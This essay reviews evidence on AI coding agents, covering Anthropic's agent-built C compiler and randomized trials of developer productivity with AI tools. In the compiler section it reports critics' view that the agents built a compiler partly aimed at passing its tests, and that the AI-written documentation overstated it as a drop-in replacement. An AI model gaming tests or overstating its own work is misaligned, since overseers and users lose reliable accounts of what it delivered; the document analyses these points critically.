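Carlini disclosed much more than Google or Cognition had in their videos. He had tried the project with earlier models, and even Opus 4.5 couldn't produce a compiler that handled large real programs. He put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same Linux bug, he set up a comparison with GCC, a compiler in development since 1987. GCC compiled most of the kernel's files and the new compiler did the rest, so if the kernel failed, the fault was in the files the new compiler had handled. As with MirrorCode, the agents had a finished program to compare theirs with. Carlini also noted that the demonstration in the video used GCC's assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a program that can run.

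Testers soon found that the example in the project's own instructions, a program that prints a greeting, did not compile on fresh installations of two common versions of Linux. *CCC vs GCC* (2026) describes this bug and a much larger test, in which the compiler handled all 2,844 C files in the Linux kernel without an error, but linking them into a working kernel failed with 40,784 errors. The tester apparently used the new compiler's own assembler for those files, so the failure shows that the claim about Linux depended on the supporting tools, not that Anthropic's video was false.

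The same tester compiled SQLite, a widely used database program. The compiled program gave correct answers but took 2 hours 6 minutes to run a benchmark that GCC's version, compiled with optimisations switched off, finished in 10.3 seconds. That is 737 times slower, but one of the 42 operations took 7,432 seconds, or about 98% of the total. The program was about ten times slower on the rest.

*CCC vs GCC* attributes the one extreme case to a small slowdown in each step, compounded over a billion steps. That can't be right, because if each step takes ten times as long, the whole program takes ten times as long, however many steps there are. GCC's version also finished the operation in 0.047 seconds, which is far too fast for a billion steps. The new compiler's version was probably doing much more work, perhaps because of a translation mistake that didn't change the answer. Chips and Cheese's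 *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical article with real measurements, found an average performance loss of more than 70% on eight standard test programs, which suggests that programs typically took a few times as long. One of the eight also crashed repeatedly on an Arm processor.

Carlini had already warned that the compiler produced slower code than GCC did with all of GCC's optimisations turned off, and that it was not yet a drop-in replacement for a real compiler. The documentation in Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, which Claude wrote, describes the compiler as a drop-in replacement. The only paragraph written by a human advises against using the code and warns that the documentation may be false.

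### Was it built only to pass the tests?

Since the agents had worked towards a set of tests, they might have produced a compiler that passed those tests and did little else. Lattner (2026), who built the Clang compiler, read the code and its published history, and in *The Claude C Compiler* he thought this was partly true. He compared the compiler to the early work of a strong undergraduate team, but he saw design choices that seemed aimed at passing tests, and he expected it to do poorly on programs outside its test suite.

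Regehr (2026) tested this with two tools from his research group that generate random C programs. Someone had already used the tools to look for miscompilations, where a compiler accepts a program but silently translates it wrongly. The new compiler had miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from the other. Regehr gave each failure he found to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to fix. After 11 fixes, he ran about 200,000 new programs from each tool and found no more miscompilations, so the true failure rate on each tool's programs is probably below about 1 in 67,000.

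Regehr's result is good evidence against the most pessimistic version of Lattner's view, because 11 small repairs could not have fixed a compiler that worked only on its own tests. But the result covers only the parts of C that his tools generate. Regehr called the compiler impressive "at some level", but he also thought the 11 bugs were basic and that people who work on production compilers wouldn't find it useful even as a prototype.

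His random programs were also all meant to be valid. The Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), by an experienced compiler writer, found that the new compiler handled several rare features of C but accepted many programs it should have rejected, such as ones that do arithmetic on a whole record instead of a number. A test suite of valid programs would never reveal this fault. The article also found that the compiler had code for one standard optimisation, but the code appeared to have no effect in a few tests.

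The published code is weaker evidence of how independently the agents worked. According to Anthropic's human-written paragraph, a person wrote test cases but never helped to debug the code. Carlini adds that he specified some of the design without going into detail. The Shape of Code noted that Anthropic had not released the prompts and guessed that people had given the model a detailed specification of how the compiler's parts should fit together. Releasing the prompts would show how detailed the instructions were.

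The phrase "from scratch" is disputed too. The agents had no internet access, but Lattner argues that the code of existing compilers was in the training data and that Claude in effect translated large parts of it. The Shape of Code searched for some of the new compiler's comments elsewhere and found no matches, which counts against word-for-word copying of those comments but not against translation. Either way, the compiler works on many real programs. Translating old ideas into a new compiler is useful, but it is weaker evidence that agents could build something without precedent.

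### A result that a computer can check

Even 200,000 tests without a failure can't rule out a bug in the next program, whereas a mathematical proof covers every case. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-made refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, described the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). The refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

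Most of what a video can hide doesn't matter here. The hypothesis would still be false if the model had failed 10,000 times first or if a mathematician had supplied the main idea. Readers need to trust the Lean checker and the translation of the hypothesis into Lean, which people can inspect, but they don't need to trust OpenAI.

The circumstances do matter for claims about the AI. If a person supplied the main idea, the proof shows what a person and a model can do together. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input. The proof can't confirm that, because it would be just as valid if people had contributed a great deal. It also doesn't show how many other famous problems the model tried and failed to solve. It does rule out the objection that the result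 only looked like a success.

### What companies should disclose

Most demonstrations don't come with a proof, so companies have to supply the missing information, most usefully the number of attempts, including attempts at tasks that never appeared in the video. One success in one attempt gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100% for the success rate, while one success in 30 gives about 0.1% to 17%. Only the first result is compatible with an excellent agent. METR put the number of runs in the title of a March 2026 note, *Observations from two CLI game reimplementation runs with Opus 4.6*, so readers know from the start not to expect a success rate.

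Complete logs of the prompts, the agent's actions and their times would let outsiders check the rest of the account. In Devin's case, they would have shown at once that the agent received only one sentence of the job advertisement. Lattner could study how the compiler developed because its history contains nearly 4,000 recorded changes, but that history doesn't include the prompts.

A company should also list every human intervention, including work done before the run. The claim "No human intervention for a week" could be accurate even if engineers spent the previous month writing tests and adjusting instructions. Carlini's account is useful because he describes this work in detail, including tests he added after watching the agents make mistakes.

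A task that an agent can do may still cost too much to be practical. If an attempt costs $20 and one in ten succeeds, each success costs $200 on average, and somebody has to check ten results to find it. The compiler's $20,000 covers what Opus 4.6 used, but not Carlini's own time or the attempts with earlier models. He thought $20,000 was still a fraction of what writing the compiler himself would have cost.

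Finally, the company should release the product, so that other people can choose the tasks. When Cognition launched Devin, most people could only join a waiting list, and Answer.AI published its 20 results ten months later. With Anthropic's compiler, a user first reported within hours that it couldn't handle the greeting program.

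## What have randomized trials found about developers who use AI?

Randomized trials have found both gains and losses. In two early studies of GitHub Copilot, which then only suggested code as people typed, developers who had it finished a task faster or completed more work than developers who didn't. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers took longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Only a few trials have tested agents, and some of those compared an agent with another AI tool rather than with unaided work.

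All of these trials address productivity claims, which a launch demonstration can't settle.

### Randomizing tasks, people or teams

If a company lets its developers decide whether to use AI, those who use it may be the most motivated, who would have finished more work anyway. Random assignment removes this selection effect if enough people take part.

Random assignment may not produce similar groups when a trial has few people. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial among 320 developers at Accenture, a consulting firm. Before the trial began, the developers assigned to get Copilot already recorded 3.64 code changes a week, compared with 2.56 in the other group.

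Researchers can randomize tasks, people or whole teams. If they randomize tasks, each developer does some tasks with AI and some without, so differences in skill largely cancel out and a small group can supply a lot of data. But such a trial can't capture benefits that take months to appear, such as those from reorganizing the work.

Randomizing developers rather than tasks is closer to how companies adopt a tool, but it requires many more developers because their output varies so much. The tool may also affect developers who don't have it, for instance if they have to review many AI-written changes from colleagues. Randomizing whole teams keeps most of these effects within one group but leaves fewer independent comparisons. Microsoft randomized access to Copilot by team among 1,130 developers, but with about six people per team, the trial had only about 180 independent assignments.

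### METR's 2025 trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomized tasks. They recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on their project for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed bug fixes, features and other work that they wanted to do anyway, split where possible into tasks of two hours or less. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether AI was allowed. If it was, the developer could use any AI tool or none. If not, the developer could not use any generative AI.

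Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They used Cursor's agent mode in 55% of the tasks where they could use AI. METR paid them $150 an hour. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long they had actively worked, including on changes that reviewers asked for.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The estimate comes from the equation

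log *T* = α + β × *AI* + δ × log *F* + error

where *T* is the time a task took, *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time needed without AI. The effect of AI is e^β − 1, so a β of about 0.174 gives 19%.

Including the forecast corrects for chance differences in difficulty between the two groups of tasks. The raw average times differed by 34%, but the AI-allowed tasks were also somewhat harder. Developers had expected them to take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. Becker and colleagues tried several other estimation methods and found a slowdown with each. Misreported times don't seem to explain the slowdown. On tasks with usable recordings, it was 25% based on the length of the recordings and 24% based on the developers' own reports.

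The trial measured the effect of being allowed to use AI, since developers could always choose not to. They used no AI in about 16% of the AI-allowed tasks whose recordings the researchers analysed. Having the option could not slow down a developer who cared only about speed and always knew when AI would help. The developers in the trial were slower when allowed to use AI, so they must have misjudged when to use it or cared about something besides speed.

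### Felt speed and measured speed

Before the tasks, developers forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%. Afterwards they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. Suppose a task took 119 minutes with AI. A developer who believes that AI saved 20% must think that the task would otherwise have taken

119 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 149 minutes,

when the trial suggests about 100.

Experts who weren't in the trial made less accurate predictions than the developers who were. Becker and colleagues described the trial's design to 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts and offered to pay them for accurate predictions. On average, the economists predicted that AI would reduce the time developers took by 39%, and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%. None of the machine-learning experts predicted a slowdown.

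METR considers the developers' misjudgment of AI's effect on their speed a more reliable finding than the slowdown itself. The confidence interval for the slowdown almost reaches zero, but even its lower end, 2% more time, is far from the 20% less time that developers believed they had taken. METR also expects this gap between belief and measurement to appear in more settings than the 19% slowdown would.

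People sometimes underestimate how much AI helps, however. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) found in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* that Copilot users took 55.8% less time, but the users' average guess was 35%. The researchers also showed a one-minute video about Copilot to the people who had worked without it and asked how much it would have helped. Their average guess was also 35%, so using the tool seems to have taught people very little about how much time it saved.

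The METR developers could still tell which tasks suited AI. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save the most time (at least a third). A developer's report that AI helps more with one kind of task than another may therefore be useful even if the claimed saving is badly wrong.

### Why might AI have slowed them down?

Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds and kept 84 hours after removing unreliable recordings. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and, to some extent, doing nothing visible on screen. Waiting took about 4% of the time and reviewing or cleaning up AI output about 9%. In a task that took 119 minutes with AI instead of 100 without it, that would be roughly 5 and 11 minutes,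 so waiting can explain only a small part of the slowdown.

The researchers considered 20 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence on the other nine.

One explanation with support for the slowdown is that developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to keep using it when it wasn't helping. Another is that they already knew the code extremely well. The slowdown was larger on tasks they had more experience with, and one developer who maintained a specialised part of a project said there was "no way agent mode can do better than me". But a developer using an unfamiliar feature of the version-control program Git thought the work would have taken three more hours without AI.

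The size of the projects and the AI's unreliability also seem to have mattered. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the result and wrote the code by hand. The fifth explanation is that the AI lacked knowledge nobody had written down. For example, a developer might know that a strange-looking line has to stay because old data depends on it, but a model without that information might delete it.

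Becker and colleagues found little support for several explanations that would have undermined the result. Developers mostly used the best models of the time, and those who worked in similar editors with and without AI were also slower with AI. The researchers found forbidden AI use in only three of 54 recordings.

Developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast task time when they could use AI. They may have done more than the task required, or the code may just have been wordier, but the difference could also be due to chance (*p* = 0.16). Some said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Developers might reasonably accept being a bit slower if the work feels easier.

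The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before were slowed by a similar amount to the rest, which is evidence against another popular explanation, lack of practice. AI did speed up the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, but a single result tells us little about anyone else.

### How much can 16 developers show?

According to separate estimates for each person, AI slowed three quarters of the developers. These estimates are very noisy because each person completed only about 15 tasks on average, so they are weak evidence that the other quarter had found better ways to use AI.

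A rough calculation shows how noisy. The confidence interval implies a standard error for β of about 0.079. With a sixteenth of the data, the standard error would be four times as large, or about 0.32. If AI slowed every developer by exactly 19%, the chance that any one of them would appear slower is

Φ(0.174 ÷ 0.32) ≈ 71%,

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. That would be about 11 developers out of 16, and METR observed 12. The count is therefore just what we would expect if AI had affected everybody equally, though it's also compatible with large differences between people.

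The interval of 2% to 39% is calculated as if the 246 tasks were independent evidence, although they come from only 16 people. If the effect of AI varies from one developer to another, the range for developers in general should be wider.

Becker and colleagues list four conclusions that their evidence does not support:

- that AI fails to speed up many or most developers;
- that it fails to speed up people outside software development;
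- that near-future AI won't speed up developers in the same setting;
- that there was no better way to use the AI systems of early 2025 in that setting.

The third point matters most now, because the developers completed most of the tasks in February and March 2025. METR's follow-up later that year suggested a speed-up, though METR considers the follow-up data unreliable. The first trial is still good evidence that capable tools can slow down experts who believe they are saving time, but it is badly out of date as an estimate of how today's agents affect developers.

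### Two trials of code completion

The two best-known trials with positive results are even older. Both tested Copilot in 2022 or 2023, when it suggested lines of code or whole functions but did not carry out tasks on its own.

Peng and colleagues hired 95 programmers through Upwork and randomly gave 45 of them Copilot. Everyone had to write a simple web server in JavaScript that passed 12 tests, which they could see. Among those who finished, programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%).

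This is strong evidence that Copilot could save a lot of time on a small, self-contained exercise, but much weaker evidence about ordinary work. Becker and colleagues point out that the models had probably seen many similar web servers in training. The experiment also paid people more for finishing faster, from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. Only 35 people in each group finished, and different kinds of people may have dropped out of the two groups, so comparing finishers loses some of the protection of randomization. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

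Cui and colleagues combined trials of developers doing their ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. They analyzed data from 4,867 developers and counted the pull requests each one completed per week. The number rose by about 26% among developers who used Copilot. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 6% to 46%.

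Many developers who could have used Copilot did not. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks, and it took reminders the following February to bring the figure to 42.5%. Comparing users with non-users would bring back the problem of keen developers. Cui and colleagues instead compared everyone who had been offered Copilot with everyone who hadn't, then scaled up the difference. If an offer raises average output by 10% and 40% of the people who receive it use the tool, the effect on users is

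10% ÷ 0.4 = 25%.

This assumes that the offer doesn't affect people who don't take it up. It also magnifies noise, and the data had plenty of it. At Microsoft, developers completed no pull requests in most weeks, while the highest count for one developer in one week was 892.

The journal version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* acknowledges that the results also varied between companies. *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024), a set of slides with preliminary figures, put the gain at 32% for Microsoft (standard error 14 points), 9% for Accenture (4 points) and 51% for the third company (41 points). The combined figure in the slides, 31%, was a plain average. Weighting the estimates by precision, in proportion to 1 ÷ (standard error)², would have produced about 11%, because Accenture's estimate was by far the most precise. A plain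 average is defensible if the true effect differs from company to company. The evidence for some gain is fairly good, but 26% is a very rough measure of its size.

Becker and colleagues also object that developers with AI might split the same work into more pull requests. Cui and colleagues answer that company norms keep pull request sizes fairly stable. That is plausible for a tool that only completes code, but it would be a riskier assumption for agents, which can open pull requests themselves.

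### Trials of coding agents

Trials of agents are scarce. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (May 2026) stated that every earlier productivity study had examined code completion or chat, but developers in METR's trial had used agent mode in more than half of their AI-allowed tasks.

Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) compared a coding agent, OpenHands, with Copilot. According to RDEL's newsletter summary, *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?*, they recruited 20 experienced Copilot users who were new to agents. Each person solved realistic tasks with both tools, in random order so that practice didn't always favor the same one. Chen and colleagues report that the agent reduced effort and helped with tasks that people might not have completed otherwise. The participants' experience with Copilot should have put the agent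 at a disadvantage, which makes the result more convincing. However, the researchers were affiliated with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands, and the study had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether either tool is better than none.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) studied both what people produced and what they understood afterwards. They gave 54 computer-science students up to 50 minutes to build a web page containing a variant of tic-tac-toe. One group had an agent that edited their code directly. The other had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic examples, so the students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, which was an old model by then.

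Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. They then answered 12 questions about their own code, such as what a particular piece did or how the page would behave if that piece changed. They scored more than 0.8 standard deviations below the chatbot group, a difference researchers usually call large.

Finally, all the students had 20 minutes to add features without the agent. The agent group still did slightly better, apparently because their code was more complete to begin with. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for how well each student had done on the first task, the agent group did worse.

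The adjusted result should be treated with caution because the tool itself affected performance on the first task. A student who did very well with only the chatbot may be a stronger programmer than one who did equally well with the agent. Balepur and colleagues also adjusted for scores on a 12-question background quiz, but a quiz that short can't capture all differences in skill. The comprehension gap is better supported because it comes from directly comparing randomly assigned groups. The gap may matter less for throwaway code than for code someone has to maintain for years.

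Code that its author understands less well may still be no harder for other people to work with. *Echoes of AI* (2025), from the software company CodeScene, reports an experiment with 151 participants, almost all of them professionals. Some participants added a feature to a web application with or without an AI assistant. New participants were then randomly assigned the resulting code and extended it without AI. The researchers detected no systematic advantage or disadvantage from the earlier use of AI. The study covers one application and assistants like Copilot and Cursor, so it doesn't rule out problems in code that agents have written with little supervision.

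| Study | Tool | People | Source of tasks | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Copilot completion, against no Copilot | 95 freelancers | One set exercise | Time taken | 55.8% less |
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot completion, against no Copilot | 4,867 company developers | Ordinary work | Pull requests per week | About 26% more |
| Becker and colleagues | Mostly Cursor with Claude, against no AI | 16 experienced open-source developers | Their own projects | Time taken | 19% more |
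| Chen and colleagues | OpenHands agent, against Copilot | 20 Copilot users | Tasks set by the researchers | Help and effort | More help from the agent, less effort |
| Balepur and colleagues | Agent, against a restricted chatbot | 54 students | One set exercise | Work completed and understanding | Better first version, weaker understanding |
| *Echoes of AI* | AI assistants, against no AI | 151 participants, mostly professionals | One set feature, then an extension | Ease of later changes | No systematic difference found |

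### How could the results have opposite signs?

The developers' knowledge of the code could be enough on its own. Suppose that prompting an agent and checking its work takes *c* minutes, that it succeeds with probability *p*, and that after a failure the developer does the whole task by hand in *t* minutes. The expected time with AI is

*c* + (1 − *p*) × *t*,

which is less than *t* only if *c* is less than *p* × *t*. Let an attempt cost 25 minutes and succeed 30% of the time. For a newcomer who would need 150 minutes by hand, the expected time is 25 + 0.7 × 150 = 130 minutes, a saving of 20. For an expert who would need 60 minutes, it is 25 + 0.7 × 60 = 67 minutes, a loss of 7. If a better agent succeeds 60% of the time, the expert's expected time falls to 49 minutes and the loss becomes a gain.

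The model is crude because it ignores that failed attempts can still be useful and that experts may write better prompts. But it fits several findings. METR's experts were slower with AI, and the slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well. In the trials that Cui and colleagues analysed, less experienced developers used Copilot more and gained more from it.

*Vibe Coding*, a review of the evidence by Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), suggests that the age of the code explains much of the disagreement, because AI saves time on new code but the gains shrink or reverse on mature projects. The review found no study designed to test this. The web-server exercise and METR's trial both fit this explanation, but the company trials are harder to reconcile with it. Microsoft's developers presumably did much of their work on existing products, yet they seem to have completed more pull requests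 with Copilot.

The outcomes differ as well. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, a systematic review, counted 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, while individual studies typically used only five. Time per task and tasks per week can in principle rise together, if AI makes each task slower but less tiring and people therefore do more of them. For this to produce both headline figures, though, developers would need

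1.26 × 1.19 ≈ 1.50

times as many hours of coding a week. Few people could find 50% more time for it, so the different measures can't explain the whole disagreement unless the pull requests also got smaller.

The tools also differed. A developer can accept or ignore a suggested line of code in a moment, but may spend an hour trying an agent on a whole task before giving up. A code-completion tool can therefore save time even if it is much less capable than an agent. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need a trial that varied each factor separately, for instance by giving the same agent to newcomers and experts on the same project.

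### Assisted developers and agents working alone

None of these trials measures what an agent can do by itself. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that METR's developers used their agent interactively.

AI can help people more or less than its performance when working alone would suggest. The 2022 version of Copilot couldn't have done the web-server exercise by itself, yet people who had it finished in less than half the time. In a separate METR evaluation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone passed the hidden tests in 38% of its runs, but developers were slower on average when they used it and its predecessor as assistants. In Merali's experiment, people with the strongest models handed in worse work than the models produced alone.

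How well people do with AI also depends on which tasks they give it, how closely they check its output and when they give up on it. In METR's trial, developers finished the task themselves whenever the AI failed, and they held all their work to their project's usual standards. An AI attempt that would count as a failure in a benchmark therefore shows up in the trial's results only as extra time.

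## Why have clean trials become harder to run, and what can replace them?

A trial like METR's in early 2025 needs people to do some of their work without AI, and more and more developers refuse. When METR repeated the trial with newer tools, these refusals distorted the data so much that METR decided to change the design. The new results suggest that AI now saves developers time, but they are weak evidence of how much, so researchers are trying other ways to measure the gain.

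### METR's second trial

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the follow-up, which began in August 2025 and covers 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had been in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. As before, developers chose their own tasks, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI.

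| Group | Change in task time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR calls the result "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to read backwards. The minus sign means that tasks took less time, so the developers were faster. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, corrects overstated claims that the follow-up showed an 18% productivity boost. That figure comes from only ten people, and both intervals in the follow-up include zero.

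The change between the two trials is somewhat better supported than the speed-up itself. With AI, tasks took 1.19 times as long as without it in the first trial, and 0.82 times as long for the developers who returned:

0.82 ÷ 1.19 ≈ 0.69

AI's effect on task time therefore improved by about 31%, and the two confidence intervals together imply a range of roughly 5% to 50%. But six of the original 16 developers did not return, so part of the change may reflect which developers returned. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

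### Missing people and missing tasks

More developers than before told METR that they would not want to do half their work without AI, even when paid $50 an hour for tasks they chose themselves. The first trial had paid $150 an hour, and the lower rate probably led more people to refuse, though METR believes the main cause was higher expectations of AI. The people who expect the most from AI are the most likely to refuse, so the trial probably understates the speed-up.

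Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they had also kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any issue that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

This too makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and half the time on the other three, which the developer holds back. The trial would find a saving of 5%, but with AI the ten tasks would take

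7 × 1.9 + 3 × 1 = 16.3 hours

instead of 20, a saving of 18.5%.

Some developers were also less likely to finish the tasks they submitted if they had to work without AI, and one developer finished none of the no-AI tasks. If developers mostly gave up on slow tasks, the tasks left in the no-AI group were unusually quick, which again hides some of AI's benefit.

All of this assumes that the missing people and tasks had more to gain from AI, but developers in the first trial were badly wrong about its average effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the public data and gives the assumption some support. AI reduced task time by 6% overall, by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. However, TFD gives no confidence intervals and picked the one-hour cut-off partly because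 it produced a larger difference.

TFD also estimates that the full set of tasks would have shown an overall time saving of about 20% if half the tasks and half the developers were missing and resembled those in the data that gained most. TFD chose these assumptions to produce a high figure, but the true saving could be higher still, because the missing tasks could include some with much larger gains. Cutting a task from 20 hours to two saves 90%, while the most any developer in the data seems to have saved is 25%. On the other hand, METR thinks the selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks.

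Agents that work in parallel also make time hard to measure, because developers often did something unrelated while an agent was running. Suppose a developer spends 15 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and the agent runs for an hour in between. Recording all 75 minutes would make AI look too slow, but forgetting some of the checking would make it look too fast. The trial's design is more clearly biased against AI, because it timed one task at a time and didn't count the benefit of getting two done at once.

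Some developers also said that the quality of their work differed with AI. The time saved understates the benefit if they wrote more tests and documentation with AI, and overstates it if the code was worse. Overall, METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the speed-up for these developers.

### Faster at what?

Even perfect time records would leave a problem of definition, because people change what they do once AI makes some tasks cheap. METR distinguishes three measures of uplift:

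- *uplift on old tasks*, how many times faster someone can do the work they did before AI;
- *uplift on new tasks*, how many times longer the work they do now would take without AI;
- *uplift in value*, how many times more valuable their output has become.

Take an analyst who used to spend six hours a day on core work and two hours on dashboards. AI makes the dashboards ten times faster and doesn't help with anything else. The old day's work now takes

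6 + 2 ÷ 10 = 6.2 hours, and 8 ÷ 6.2 ≈ 1.3.

If the analyst still spends two hours a day on dashboards, they make ten times as many. Without AI, the new day's output would have taken

6 + 2 × 10 = 26 hours, and 26 ÷ 8 = 3.25.

So the same tool makes the analyst either 1.3 or 3.25 times as fast, depending on whether we measure the old day's work or the new day's, and the gain in value should lie between the two. With AI, the analyst can match the old day's value in 6.2 hours, so if value grows in proportion to time, a full day is worth at least 1.3 times as much as before. Without AI, the analyst could use 26 hours to produce everything in the new day, or something they liked better, so 26 unaided hours are worth at least as much as the new day. By the same assumption, those 26 hours are worth 3.25 times an unaided eight-hour day, so the gain can't be larger than that.

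Where the gain falls depends on how useful the extra dashboards are. One common economic formula would make the day's value proportional to

(core work)^0.75 × (dashboards)^0.25,

so ten times as many dashboards would raise it by a factor of 10^0.25 ≈ 1.8. With this formula, two hours a day on dashboards is the best choice both before and after AI.

In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove the ordering of the three measures by assuming that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to create the most value. Real workers may not meet these conditions. If the analyst makes nine-tenths of the dashboards for fun and nobody uses those, the day's work is worth no more than before, even though the analyst could do the old work 1.3 times as fast.

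Cunningham and Whitfill use the name "Cadillac tasks" for work that people take on only because AI has made it easy. One of them started building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Work that would have taken months now took minutes, but he had built almost no personal software before, which suggests it was never worth much to him. They think such tasks may partly explain why workers report being two to ten times as productive while national productivity grows only modestly.

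METR's second trial doesn't exactly fit any of the three measures. The developers had started to choose different kinds of tasks because of AI, but they kept some of the tasks best suited to AI out of the trial. The mix of tasks in the trial was therefore probably between their old mix and their new one.

### Giving everyone the same task

Developers can't hold back tasks if researchers set them, as Peng and colleagues and Merali did. But researchers still have to find people who will work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) avoids this problem by giving everyone AI and varying only the model.

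In this pilot, Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that gives a model extra training. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight:

8 ÷ 4.4 ≈ 1.8

Hua suspects that a higher-scoring model led to no more merges because developers mostly gave it work the older one could already do. The pilot's result fits that explanation. Its task left room for improvement, because a script can nearly always run faster, and the better model made a large difference. However, Hua's developers mostly moved between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which is newer than Opus 4.6.

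A single task can't show how much the newer model helps with work in general, and this one suits agents unusually well because an agent can change the script, time it and try again without asking anybody. The figure of 1.8 is also a comparison between two models, so it doesn't show how much either improves on working without AI. Researchers could compare each new model with the last and multiply the results, but the product would apply only to similar tasks, and the errors would accumulate.

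### Assigning whole people, or paying them more

Another option on METR's list is to assign each person to work either always with AI or always without it. People would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but they would be more tempted to refuse to take part, because half the participants would lose AI altogether.

The estimates would also be much less precise. Suppose developers' speeds vary so much that one standard deviation is a factor of two. If METR had split its 57 developers into two groups and AI had no effect, the confidence interval for the change in task time would run from about −31% to +44%. An effect of −18% would be too small to distinguish from chance variation. Adjusting for how fast each person worked before the trial would help, but a convincing study would still need many more people.

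A short experiment with high pay might persuade more people to give up AI for a while. METR's survey of technical workers, discussed below, gives a rough idea of how high the pay would need to be. The median respondent would have sacrificed 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which is $2,900 for someone who earns $10,000 a month. METR considers this weak evidence because Claude estimated the salaries and some respondents gave amounts above their entire pay.

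The cost also rises as AI improves. If a task takes two hours with AI and 20 without, paying someone $150 an hour to do it costs $300 with AI and $3,000 without.

### Estimating the missing half from transcripts

Coding agents record everything they do, so researchers can study real work without asking anyone to change how they work. In *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents*, Amy Deng of METR (2026) used 5,305 transcripts that seven METR employees produced with Claude Code in January 2026.

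GPT-4o summarised the agent's actions in long transcripts, and GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the parts that succeeded. Deng measured the time people spent by adding up the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. Dividing the estimated time by the time spent gave a time-savings factor of about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

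The estimates of time without AI are rough. Deng compared the AI judge's estimates with 34 human ones and found that they were typically within a factor of two or three, and that most were too high. Several employees estimated their own savings for a few days, and all gave figures lower than Deng's. Since people in the first METR trial overestimated how much AI helped them, the employees' lower figures are a reason to think the calculated savings are too large.

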